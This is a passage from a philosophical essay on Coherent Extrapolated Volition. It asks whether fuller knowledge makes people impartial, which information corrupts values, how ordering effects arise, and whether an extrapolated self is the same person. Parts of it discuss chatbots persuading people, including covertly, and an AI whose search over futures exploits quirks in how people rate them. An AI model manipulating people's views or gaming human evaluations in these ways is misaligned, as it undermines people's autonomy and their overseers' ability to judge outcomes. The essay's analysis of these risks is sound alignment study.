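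Carlsmith has a more basic doubt about whether each of us is already running a determinate "figure out my values" computation and merely doesn't know its output. He says people who find this picture attractive seem to assume so, and he compares the hope to thinking that a seed has already determined the tree. Most people have no explicit plan for figuring out their values. At best, a plan is implicit in their habits of thought. There may well be a fact about what Giovanni would decide in any fully described situation, but treating one of those decisions as the execution of his plan, and the others as noise or error, takes substantial interpretation.

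Yudkowsky could reply that Giovanni needn't run the computation himself, because any fully specified function has a fixed output, provided that it eventually stops. But someone still has to choose the function. One function might force Giovanni to give up a judgment today, and would then output that he may buy the suit. Another might first let him spend a month with the families of children whom donations had saved, and might then output that he must give the money away. Both outputs would be as fixed as the digits of π, and Giovanni may never have had a settled view about which function should be used to extrapolate his views.

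## Whether knowing other people's experiences would make someone impartial

If Giovanni spent a month with those families, he would learn what their children's survival means to them. He might also come to care about them, but only if that kind of knowledge brings concern with it or he was already disposed to care.

Learning that the diamond was in box B exposed the conflict between Fred and his rival instead of ending it. But if each also knew exactly what it would be like for the other to have the diamond or lose it, and this made each care equally about both of them, they would agree that it should go to whoever wanted it more. If such knowledge affected everyone this way, CEV's "knew more" clause would bring selfish people towards agreement without help from the clauses about character. The AI would hardly need to consult all of humanity, since any one fully informed person would give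 everyone's wishes due weight.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known argument for a conclusion like this in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

### Hare's argument

Hare begins with what it takes to know another person's suffering. He compares two statements:

1. I now prefer, with strength *S*, that *x* should happen if I were in her situation.
2. If I were in her situation, I would prefer, with strength *S*, that *x* should happen.

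Hare claims that I cannot know what I would want in another person's situation, and what being in it would be like, without now wanting the same thing for the case where I am in it. Being in her situation means having her body, character and desires as well as her circumstances. *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's moral theory, gives the example of a man who dislikes opera and imagines being someone who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. If Hare is right, the man now wants *Rigoletto* played in the case where he is that opera lover, though he still doesn't want to hear it as himself. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named Hare's principle Conditional Reflection.

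Hare holds that someone who sincerely says he "ought" to do something is expressing a preference that it be done. The speaker is also committed to the same judgment about every exactly similar case, including the one in which he and the person affected have changed places.

Hare applies both steps to a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. Hare gives no numbers, but suppose the driver's wish to move the bicycle has a strength of 3 and the cyclist's wish to have it left alone has a strength of 2. When the driver fully imagines being the cyclist, he acquires a preference of strength 2 against moving the bicycle if he were in the cyclist's position. If he judges that he ought to move it, his judgment applies both to his actual situation and to the one where he is the cyclist, so he has to weigh 3 against 2. The preference for moving it is stronger, so he can accept that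 judgment and move the bicycle. If the cyclist's wish had a strength of 5, he would have to leave it there.

Hare thinks that full knowledge turns a conflict between two people into a conflict within one person, like the one you face when your own bicycle is in the way of your parking. Moving it is a nuisance, but not being able to park is a bigger one, so you move it. If he is right, anyone who knows the facts and uses moral language consistently will become a preference utilitarian, someone who favours whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by their strength.

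In his earlier work, Hare allowed for an exception, since a committed Nazi might accept that he himself should be killed if he were a Jew. The 1981 argument removes this exception, because a Nazi who fully imagined being each of his victims would acquire each victim's preference against being killed.

### Whether understanding a wish means sharing it

Hare supports his first step with a claim about the word "I". Someone who thinks of the person going to the dentist as himself already wants that person not to suffer. Hare concludes that calling someone "I", even in imagination, partly means taking that person's side.

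*Logic Fact and representation* objects that this doesn't fit Hare's account of prescribing, on which to prescribe is to tell someone to make something happen. A sentence beginning "If I were in that situation, I would prefer" doesn't tell anyone to do anything. And if "I" did carry this extra commitment, we could probably drop the commitment and use "I" purely descriptively, as Hare had recommended for other words that mix description with approval. A person could then say accurately what they would feel in someone else's place without taking a side.

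The claim about equal strength is also doubtful, even when the imagined person is oneself. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, observes that if his house were on fire, his desire for his family and himself to get out would drive almost everything else from his mind. He knows this now and takes sensible precautions, but he doesn't now have a preference that strong, and it wouldn't be rational to have one. Hare could answer that the precautions are weaker only because a fire is unlikely, and that Williams's present preference about what happens if there is a fire is as strong as it should be. But Williams points out that we generally have no independent way to measure how strong such a preference is.

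Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives a case in which the preference shouldn't carry over at all. Knowing that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist doesn't make me want my sadistic self to cause pain, because I think that preference is corrupt. Yudkowsky says much the same about the version of himself addicted to heroin, so he rejects Hare's first step even for his own future selves. A CEV built as he wants could hardly rely on that step to produce concern for strangers.

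The most direct objection is that some people understand others' suffering and don't mind it. A torturer may know very well what his victim feels and use that knowledge to choose what to do next. Williams says that such understanding is part of what distinguishes a cruel person from one who is merely brutal or indifferent. The cruel person has no wish to help, not even one that his enjoyment outweighs.

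Hare had limited his claim to the sense of "know" that moral thinking requires. Williams replies that moral thinking requires only knowledge, and that people can use the same knowledge for immoral ends. I think Williams has the better argument. Hare could protect his claim by refusing to say that the torturer knows, but then "knew more" would mean "knew more and cared more", and the programmers would have to supply the caring. Connie Rosati's empathetic advisor, who understands how a tactless woman's friends feel, has a capacity for empathy as well as more information.

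In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) gives a biological reason to distinguish knowledge from aims. Keeping track of the world helps an animal only if it also has suitable aims. For example, knowing where a lion is won't help someone who tries to pet it.

### Two wishes that don't conflict

Even if full knowledge did produce the preferences Hare describes, they would be about a hypothetical case. The driver would want the bicycle left alone in the case where he is the cyclist. This is different from wanting it left alone in the actual case, where the cyclist is someone else.

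Rabinowicz credits G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson with seeing that this leaves a gap in the argument. Moving the bicycle satisfies the driver's wish about the actual case and doesn't frustrate his wish about the imaginary one. Similarly, someone who wants to carry an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home otherwise has two wishes that don't conflict. By contrast, when the driver's own bicycle is in the way, both of his wishes are about what happens now.

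Hare relies on the word "ought" to bring the two wishes together, since a moral judgment must give the same answer for both cases. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes that, on Hare's own theory, anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by not making moral judgments. This matters for CEV, which asks what people would want, not what they would say they ought to do. A selfish driver could learn everything about the cyclist, form no view about what he ought to do, and still want the parking space.

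The requirement of a single answer also fails to give everyone equal weight when there are more than two people. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher wants to cycle to a meeting, with a strength of 4. Two students are waiting for him and would rather he drove, with strengths of 3 and 2. Together, their preferences outweigh his by 5 to 4. But he has acquired one preference for the case where he is the first student and another for the case where he is the second. He compares his preference for cycling with each of these separately, and it is stronger both times, by 4 to 3 and by 4 to 2. He can therefore prescribe cycling for all three cases.

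Hare replied to Persson that we can imagine occupying all the roles in turn, as someone might in a universe that repeated itself. *Logic Fact and representation* answers that the wishes still wouldn't conflict, because they would then concern different occasions, whereas the students are both waiting on the same day.

Persson suggested that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three people he is. If he has an equal chance of being each, cycling has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. This is the utilitarian answer, but the pretense makes him impartial by taking knowledge away, whereas "knew more" adds it. Hare rejected the suggestion because he wanted no make-believe in moral reasoning.

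Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to get the same answer without pretence. The teacher needs one preference, *x*, that applies to all three cases, and he should change his existing preferences as little as possible to reach it. If we measure the change by adding up squares, he has to minimize

(*x* − 4)² + (*x* + 3)² + (*x* + 2)²

The answer is the average of the three preferences, which is again −1/3. But if we add up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, the answer is the middle preference. This can change the decision. For preferences of 6, 0 and −3, the average is 1, which favours the act, while the middle preference is 0, which is neutral. The teacher could know everything about everyone's wishes and still not know which measure to use. Rabinowicz is also puzzled that the measure leading to utilitarianism is the one that penalizes large changes more heavily, because that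 looks like a concern for fairness, which utilitarians don't have.

Zeno Vendler offered a simpler solution. He thought that when the teacher imagines being a student, he imagines the actual situation from another point of view, not a different situation. All his preferences would then be about the same event, so they would conflict after all. Rabinowicz replies that this undermines the first step, because the teacher cares about what would happen to him in other circumstances only because he cares about the particular person he is. If imagining being a student only changes his viewpoint, the person in the student's place is still the student, and the teacher's concern for himself doesn't extend to that person. Hare himself told Vendler that he might not care about the suffering of another "I" as he does about his own.

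This problem seems to me more serious than the arithmetic. If the imagined person is really me, my wishes about him don't conflict with what I want now, but if he is someone else, I need some other reason to share his wishes.

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a more limited argument of the same kind. He thinks the argument places important constraints on people's moral judgments but agrees that it doesn't establish utilitarianism on its own.

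### An agent with everyone's desires

If Hare's argument worked, a person who knew everything would have a preference matching every preference of everyone she affected. Williams calls this figure the World Agent and doubts that the idea makes sense. She would need deeper values to decide between her many conflicting projects, but she would also have acquired everyone else's deeper values, so she would have too many of those as well. Williams thinks we can understand such a collection of desires only as the desires of different people.

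Hare can reply that the World Agent needs no deeper values, since she can act on the strongest combination of preferences. This rule is definite, but it can favour persecuting a minority. Suppose a million racists would each get satisfaction of strength 1 from persecuting a thousand people, each of whom wants with strength 500 to be left alone. The racists' preferences total 1,000,000 and the minority's total 500,000, so the World Agent sides with the racists. Williams objects that the number of racists should not be relevant, even when the minority's total is larger.

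Taking on other people's desires also conflicts somewhat with knowing more than they do. To identify completely with the thirsty woman, the World Agent would have to want to drink from the glass, as she does. But the World Agent knows that it probably contains bleach. Hare's answer is to use the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. This is sensible, but the World Agent is then correcting the woman's point of view, as CEV's AI would, rather than simply sharing it.

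Roderick Firth proposed in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine every event and experience. Firth also required the observer to be dispassionate and disinterested, with no special attachment to particular people or things. He evidently didn't think he could count on knowledge alone to make the observer impartial. This doesn't prove that knowledge is insufficient, since he may only have been cautious.

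Williams also points out that if an observer like Firth's has no motive apart from impartiality, it has no reason to choose anything and might as well frustrate as many preferences as possible. It would still be impartial if it were equally indifferent to everyone. CEV would need its extrapolated people to care equally about others, which requires that they care about others to begin with.

### Whether pain reveals its own badness

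Another argument, which doesn't require anyone to imagine changing places, starts from the claim that we learn that pain is bad by feeling it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette makes this claim in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), as does Neil Sinhababu in "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism". When a woman burns her hand, she is aware of how the burn feels, and its badness is part of that feeling, not an opinion she forms afterwards. Nothing in the feeling makes it bad only because it is hers, so if a stranger's burn feels the same, it must be bad in the same way. A selfish person who knew exactly how the stranger's burn felt would therefore know that something bad was happening.

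This has some advantages over Hare's argument. It doesn't depend on the meaning of "I" or "ought", and the badness belongs to the stranger's actual pain, not to an imaginary case where the pain is mine. It also explains why most people find it odd to ask what is wrong with agony.

But the burn may show the woman only how strongly she wants it to stop, and not that it is bad. *Pain and Evil* (Hare 1964) discusses a possible reading of Kurt Baier's view on which we call a certain sensation "pain" only when we dislike it, and could have the same sensation without disliking it. Some patients with brain damage report feeling pain that doesn't bother them. Rawlette and Sinhababu can answer that these patients' pain is no longer unpleasant, and that only unpleasantness is bad. A critic can agree but say that unpleasantness is just wanting a feeling to stop. In that case, the woman knows only that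 the stranger wants his pain to stop, which the selfish person never denied.

The strongest reply is that even if pain is bad whoever feels it, knowing this might not move anyone to prevent it. Sinhababu defends the view, derived from Hume, that beliefs lead to action only with the help of a desire. On that view, a selfish man could learn from his own burns that all pain is bad and still do nothing for a stranger in pain, because he has no desire to prevent bad things. The argument for impartiality might show that he is making a moral mistake, but CEV is based on what he would want, and learning that all pain is bad might not change that.

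Gibbard would not even grant that the man must reach the moral conclusion. He agrees with G. E. Moore that two people could accept all the facts of empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Neither need be ignorant, illogical or confused about the concepts. Rawlette and Sinhababu would say that how pain feels is extra evidence, but both people in Moore's example have presumably been in pain, so they would already have that evidence.

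### What psychologists have found

These arguments concern perfect knowledge, which nobody has, so experiments can only show what happens when people learn a little more about someone else's suffering or think about it harder.

In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, 44 women watched "Elaine", an actress, apparently receiving painful electric shocks. They could offer to take the remaining shocks in her place. The researchers had told some of the women that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others that she didn't. Among those who could easily leave instead of watching more, 10 out of 11 offered to help when they thought Elaine was like them, compared with 2 out of 11 when they thought she wasn't. Both groups saw the same evidence of her pain, so the difference in concern came from something else.

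In other experiments, Batson asked people to imagine how a person in need feels. This often made them more willing to help than people told to remain objective, which seems to favour Hare. But the help could be far from impartial. In a 1995 study, students heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of other children who had a stronger claim. About a third of the students who had tried to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

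Hare could fairly answer that these students had imagined only one child. If they had imagined all the children on the list equally vividly, their sympathies might have balanced. An AI could try to predict whether that would happen, but the experiment gives no evidence about it. The experiment does show that partial knowledge can make people less fair than they were without it.

The effect of deliberate imagining may also be smaller than it once seemed. In a 2020 meta-analysis, William McAuliffe and colleagues compared people given such instructions with people given none. Telling people to stay objective lowered their concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings didn't significantly raise it. One explanation is that most people already imagine others' feelings to some extent without being asked, which would leave less for further imagining to add.

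Group loyalty affects concern too. In a 2010 study by Grit Hein and colleagues, football fans watched another man receive painful shocks and could choose to take half of his pain themselves. They did this more often for a supporter of their own team than for a rival fan. When the victim was a rival fan, activity in a brain region associated with reward predicted that they wouldn't help. The study was small, and brain activity is an uncertain guide to what people feel. But the fans could see that both men were in pain, so ignorance of the rival's pain is unlikely to explain why they helped him less often.

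Psychopathy is the closest real case to Williams's cruel person. In 1996, James Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic prisoners and 25 other prisoners stories that can be understood only by working out what the characters think and feel. The psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others. A year later, Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic and 18 other prisoners while measuring how much they sweated. The two groups responded similarly to threatening pictures, but the psychopathic prisoners responded less to pictures of people in distress.

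This looks like understanding without concern, but Hare's defenders can reply that psychopathic people may lack the experiential knowledge his argument requires. They may feel less fear themselves, and someone can work out that a character in a story is afraid without knowing what fear is like. A 2013 study by Harma Meffert and colleagues weakens this reply. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while the men watched films of hands that caressed, hurt or rejected one another. At first, the offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain areas that are also active when a person has such experiences himself. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Some psychopathic people may therefore be able to share other people's feelings but usually not do so.

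Hare could reply, correctly, that none of these people fully knew the other person's suffering. But if the only sign of full knowledge is that someone has begun to care, no experiment could provide evidence against his view.

### What more knowledge does to the concern people already have

Much indifference comes from ignorance. Suppose a woman gives a stranger's interests one hundredth of the weight she gives her own. Helping him would make her 2 units worse off, and she thinks it would make him 50 units better off. She counts his benefit as 50/100, or 0.5, so she doesn't help. If she learns that he would be 500 units better off, she counts his benefit as 5, and she helps. Knowing more has made her behave much better without changing her values. But if she gave his interests no weight at all, no fact about how much he needed help would change her decision.

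Agreement requires much more concern than this. If the diamond is worth 10 to Fred and 8 to his rival, the rival will want Fred to have it only if he gives Fred's interests more than four fifths of the weight he gives his own. He may learn that Fred wants it more, but unless that knowledge also makes him care more about Fred, he will still want the diamond for himself.

Vivid knowledge of another person's experience may sometimes make someone care more about that person, as it seems to have done for the students who imagined Sheri's feelings. An AI that relied on this would need to predict whose suffering each person would respond to, and whether the response would be sympathy. If someone gives a stranger's interests a weight of minus one hundredth, learning that an injury would do the stranger 500 units of harm rather than 50 makes inflicting it ten times as attractive.

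## Information that corrupts or destabilizes a person's values

Some information seems to damage a person's values. True facts and valid arguments can leave her with values she would now call worse, without giving her anything she would now call a good reason for the change. By contrast, learning how much an injury would hurt a stranger doesn't change the values of a man who wishes the stranger ill, though it makes the injury more attractive to him. An AI that extrapolates a person's volition by supplying more knowledge and arguments may well supply some corrupting information. It can't simply avoid whatever would change her values in ways she now dislikes, because that would exclude much of the moral progress Yudkowsky hopes for.

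### How information does damage

Some facts do damage when a person pictures them vividly. Everyone at a dinner party knows that the other guests have intestines. A guest who couldn't stop picturing them might never enjoy a meal with friends again, though she would have learned nothing new. Her picture is accurate, like the film of the farm accident that put Ana off farming. Allan Gibbard used cases of this kind against full-information theories in his book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990).

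The philosopher John Schwenkler describes a less dramatic case. He has decided to spend the morning working on a paper, and a devil tempts him to watch soccer instead. The devil reminds him that the deadline is far away, that he can easily make up the time, and that many of the other authors will probably be late. All of this may be true. Schwenkler can't protect himself by never reconsidering a decision, because in a family emergency it would be mad not to reconsider.

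Arguments can also persuade people regardless of their merit. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Bob, a fiery orator who convinces you that two plus two is five. Anyone can show by counting that you are wrong, but there would be no such check if Bob convinced you that loyalty matters more than kindness.

An experience can change a person's values without giving her any argument. Carlsmith describes bliss machines whose users regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. The machines send the brain very strong reward signals, but these are the same kind of signals that travel, good food and romantic love produce. Someone who cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too. She could call the change an addiction or conclude that she had been missing something.

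Some stimuli might act on the brain without even being pleasant. Arbital's page on extrapolated volition, which the discussion site LessWrong now hosts, mentions rotating spirals of pixels that effectively hack a human brain. Nobody has shown that an image can rewrite someone's values, but flashing images can trigger seizures in some people, so an image can affect a brain without persuading anyone. The possibility matters more for a superintelligent AI than for a human adviser, because an AI that looked for everything that would change a person's mind might find such spirals.

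Carlsmith's hardest example doesn't fit neatly with any of these. In it, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who ultimately care only about themselves. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. She considers the book brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

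### Strong persuasion without much insight

Bob is imaginary, but AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than expert human speakers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human speakers argue for British policies in text conversations. The human speakers included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

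Much of this lead seems to have come from how much the AI wrote. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Without those limits, it beat the same debaters by 4.1 points.

People who hear more facts may learn more, so some of this change could well have been insight. But how quickly an advocate can write has no bearing on whether a policy is good. If an extrapolated person heard both sides of a question and one side supplied five times as many words, she might agree with that side because it said more. The AI would therefore need a rule for how much each side may say, as well as a rule against saying anything false.

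In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against people's existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved supporters away from the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. On average, support shifted about 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued.

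The same method thus moved people toward opposite conclusions. Both groups may still have gained some insight, because each may have heard good points it had missed. Two people who have each heard only one side should both shift their views when they hear the other. To distinguish learning from mere persuasion, researchers would have to give everyone both cases, vary the order, and see whether people reached the same view.

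Velez and colleagues also tested a covert version, in which the chatbot raised the policy only when it fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. The effect was small partly because 40 percent of the people in this group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. If their opinions didn't change at all, the others' opinions moved by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.6), still only a sixth of the average effect of the open conversation.

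The covert result is reassuring about everyday chatbot use, where people mostly talk about other things, but less so about extrapolation. A person whom the AI imagines considering all the arguments is much more like the people who had the open conversation, except that she would have thousands of such conversations.

### When the order decides

The order of the evidence shouldn't affect a perfect reasoner's beliefs about facts. Suppose she thinks two explanations are equally likely. One piece of evidence favours the first explanation by 3 to 1, and another favours the second by 2 to 1. She combines them by multiplying the odds, and since 3 × ½ equals ½ × 3, she ends up with odds of 3 to 2 for the first explanation whichever piece she sees first.

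A person's final values may depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose a woman will read two books, one that makes egoism attractive and one that makes altruism attractive. Her outlook starts at 0 on a scale from −100 (complete egoist) to 100 (complete altruist). The first book she reads moves her 40 points toward its side and makes her suspicious of the other side, so the second book moves her back only 20. She ends at −20 if she reads the egoist book first and at 20 if she reads the altruist book first.

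This is path dependence, and it means that being fully informed may not determine a single set of wishes. Both versions of the woman have read the same two books and forgotten nothing, but one is more egoistic and the other more altruistic. Averaging them gives 0, an outlook that neither holds. Letting her reread the books would help only if her suspicion wore off. Ten books could be read in 3,628,800 different orders.

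Ordinary lives seem to work this way to some extent. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you happen to meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might now care about quite different things.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also reviews research on smaller effects, which shows that survey answers depend on the order of the questions and that people often value something more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. These effects make it hard to assume that order never matters, but they don't show that a person who eventually learned everything would end up with very different values depending on where she began. Some early influences may fade as she learns more.

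### Keeping the novel out

An AI might use any of several rules to keep the altruist's extrapolated self away from the egoist novel. We should also test each rule on a book we would want it to allow. Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of his life as a slave helped turn readers against slavery. Suppose a slaveholder would free his slaves if he read it.

The simplest rule is to admit only truths. This keeps out Bob's arithmetic but not the novel, since a writer can make egoism attractive by choosing which truths to tell, as the devil did with the deadline. The rule may not even keep out the spirals. A list of the colour of every pixel would be a true description of the image and probably harmless, but the same facts shown as a picture would be harmful.

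Another rule rejects any method of persuasion that would have worked no matter the conclusion. Carlsmith developed this test in discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. It rules out Bob's method if he can convince people of anything, and it raises doubts about a chatbot that can argue people into or out of the same policy. But the novel may persuade readers through its content. An equally gripping novel about the joys of eating bricks might not have persuaded them.

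The rule also rejects too much. A woman who loves her home town would probably have loved a different town if she had grown up there, yet few people would call her love a corruption. The rule is appealing in factual matters because we can't learn what is true from a method that can establish anything. If there is no independent truth about values, the rule needs some other justification for values.

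Railton's advice model offers a different protection, because the informed self only advises the actual person and doesn't impose its own wants on her. This helps when the two have different tastes, as with Griffin's caviar. It helps much less when the information has changed how the advisor thinks people should live, since a woman converted by the novel may sincerely recommend egoism to her former self.

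Shemmer describes a similar case in which someone's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self wants the actual person to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Shemmer would therefore rule out the advice. The same restriction would rule out the egoist's advice to the altruist. But, as with the man who despises gay people, it might also rule out advice from a version of the slaveholder who had read Douglass.

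The AI could instead ask the present self to approve each step. The altruist would refuse to read the novel if she knew what it would do to her. Rationality may even require her to refuse if she isn't certain that she would update her beliefs correctly. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected value should always accept free, relevant information, but Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes this certainty.

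The thirsty woman's glass shows how. By her own probabilities, drinking without a test was worth 0.8999, and a free test would raise this to 0.9999. Suppose she fears that she will misread the result, and so leave the glass if it holds water and drink if it holds bleach. If the chance of this is *m*, taking the test is worth

0.9999 × (1 − *m*) − 0.1 × *m*

This falls below 0.8999 once *m* is more than about 9 percent, so she should refuse the test. Neth's argument concerns beliefs, but the altruist is in a similar position with her values, because she expects the novel to make her act badly by her current standards.

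The slaveholder, however, can also refuse to read Douglass because he can predict that the book will make him do something he now opposes. Approval also depends on what the AI tells people beforehand. If it asked the altruist to read a celebrated novel about how to live, she might say yes. She might also agree to read it one chapter at a time, even if she would refuse the whole book.

Requiring the same result in every order works for the two books in the earlier example. One order produces an egoist and the other an altruist, so the AI would leave the matter open. But the egoist novel might convert people whenever they read it, in which case every order that included it would lead to egoism. Carlsmith imagines an idea like this that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Their agreement would show only that the idea had taken over all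 of them. The rule would also discard a person's love for Suzy and much else that depends on chance but does no harm.

Yudkowsky suggested giving distant selves more power to forbid than to command. This offers little protection here, because the egoist and the slaveholder who has read Douglass are probably both only at medium distance. A veto can also do harm, for example by blocking the cure for Brad's cancer.

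Later in the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky worries that rules like this one might make it too hard for humanity to agree on large improvements to the programmers' first design. He decides to treat them as optional features of a good future and to include them at the start only if they wouldn't hinder those improvements.

Combining all six rules wouldn't solve the problem, because the combined filter would reject whatever any one rule rejects. It could keep the novel from the altruist, but it would then also keep Douglass from the slaveholder and discard the woman's love for her home town.

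### Values far from familiar conditions

These rules assume that the person's values were sound before the novel or the machine changed them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this assumption in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. For example, a program that recognizes cats in ordinary photographs may label a pattern of noise a cat with high confidence. Dai argued that human values may have the same weakness. People's feelings about what is good developed in a fairly narrow range of conditions and may make no sense when applied to a world that technology has transformed.

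He also argued that an AI trying to find out what people like most might in effect be searching for cases that fool their values. Suppose a woman rates nearly all possible futures sensibly, on a scale from 0 to 10, but a quirk of her mind makes her rate one in a million at 100. If a friend described ten futures to her, there would be only a 0.001 percent chance that they included one she would rate 100. An AI that searched a billion futures would find about a thousand that she would rate 100, and if it chose the future she rated highest, it would always choose one of these, even though no one had lied to her or changed her values.

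This is a serious problem for extrapolation, which aims to take people well beyond familiar conditions. A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* made a related point, borrowing the phrase "crash space" from the writer R. Scott Bakker. The commenter would trust a wiser version of himself more than himself, as long as that version stayed within the range of conditions in which humans evolved, but he would expect its values to break down outside that range.

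Another commenter observed that people also use morality to cooperate, attack rivals and gain status, and asked whether we should imagine the idealized self in a world where morality still has these uses. Someone who thought alone for centuries would have nobody to cooperate with or impress, so some of her moral feelings might weaken. Losing a taste for public denunciation might improve her, but she could also lose her sense of fairness for the same reason, and that would not be an improvement.

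Still, unfamiliar conditions don't always make values worse. Humans evolved in small groups, and many now care about people on other continents whom they will never meet. If we trusted only the judgments that suited small groups, we would have to distrust this concern. Dai's argument gives an AI good reason to be careful with values in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show which of the resulting judgments are mistakes.

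### Whether corruption is more than a change we dislike

A sceptic can say that there are no such mistakes. When a program finds a cat in a pattern of noise, it is wrong because there is no cat. If there is no moral truth independent of what people value, there is no similar fact for the altruist to get wrong when she becomes an egoist. Before reading the novel, she would call the change corruption, and afterwards she calls it learning. The sceptic thinks that she is only expressing her current values each time, and that neither version of her has noticed something the other missed.

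A person may approve of how new information changed her values, but this doesn't show that the change was an improvement, since successful brainwashing would produce the same approval. A sceptic will add that her disapproval beforehand doesn't show that the information is corrupting, since a slaveholder might disapprove of reading Frederick Douglass.

Moral truth would help less than the sceptic suggests. It would give "corruption" a clear meaning, because a corrupting book would be one that led readers away from the truth. But the altruist would still have to decide whether this novel was such a book, using only the standards of reasoning she already had. Carlsmith allows that if moral truth exists, even people's idealized attitudes might fail to reach it.

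The best answer to the sceptic relies directly on those standards. It builds on the idea, from the page LessWrong hosts, that a person's own conditions distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change her mind. On this view, a change is corrupting if the way it happens does not meet her conditions. Whether a book corrupts its reader can then be a matter of fact even if there is no independent moral truth, because how the book changes her is a question of psychology.

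The answer therefore depends on how the novel works, which Carlsmith doesn't specify. In one possible version, the novel describes so many ungrateful beneficiaries, in such detail, that the altruist stops picturing anyone who needs help. If someone explained this to her, she would probably say it was no reason to stop caring, so that version corrupts her by her own standards.

Another version might teach her something about herself. In Carlsmith's example, Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. If the novel made the altruist realize that her generosity had always been a bid for admiration, and she already thought such generosity was worthless, then losing it would count as learning. She might still be wrong to conclude that she should care only about herself, since she could look for a better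 reason to help people.

Kanwal and Tran also want to judge both how values change and what they change into. They propose that AI systems should influence people's preferences only in ways that keep them coherent, grounded in evidence, free from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These requirements are sensible for a system that people use every day, but an egoist can be coherent and content with her conversion. The judgment in this case therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as manipulation, and the AI would again need the altruist's own standards to decide that.

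Relying on a person's standards has a drawback when the standards are bad. The slaveholder may accept that people who have lived through something are good witnesses to it. If so, an AI could use that standard to justify giving him Douglass's book, even though he doesn't want to read it. But if he sincerely believes that a slave's testimony should never count, and would still believe it after correcting all his factual mistakes, then by his standards a book that persuades him to free his slaves has corrupted him.

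## Whether the extrapolated person is still the same person

If the slaveholder read Douglass and freed his slaves, his neighbours might say that he had become a different person. They would mean that his character had changed, which makes sense only if the man who freed the slaves is the same man who had owned them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates such changes from the question of numerical identity, which is whether an earlier being and a later one are one thing or two.

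Someone who doubts that an extrapolated person is "the same person" may mean that she wouldn't be numerically identical to the original, or that her verdict shouldn't have authority over the original. One of these doubts can be justified without the other. A brainwashed prisoner is numerically the same man his captors took, but we wouldn't let his new opinions settle what he wanted before.

CEV's AI would only predict the changed person, but we can still ask whether someone would survive the changes if they were actually made.

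### What it takes to survive a change

Since the early twentieth century, most philosophers writing about survival have thought it depends on some psychological link between the earlier and later person. Memory is the obvious candidate, but it fails in a case the encyclopedia describes. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but as an old woman she remembers her legal career and nothing of her youth. If survival depended on memory alone, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman, which is impossible.

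Philosophers therefore distinguish psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Two selves are connected if they are directly linked, as when the later one remembers what the earlier one did, carries out her intentions or still has her traits. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping links joins them, even if no single link joins them directly. The old woman is continuous with the student but has little direct connection with her.

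Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal Identity* that these links, rather than identity, are what matters in survival. He relied on a case from David Wiggins in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both people who wake up remember the original person's life and have her character. They are two people, so they can't both be her, and there is no good reason to pick one. But people do survive having half their brain removed to treat severe epilepsy. If she would survive when only one transplant succeeded, it is hard to see how she could die because both did. Parfit concluded that her relation to each of the two people is as good as survival, whatever we say about identity. Since the links can be stronger or weaker, what matters in survival is a matter of degree.

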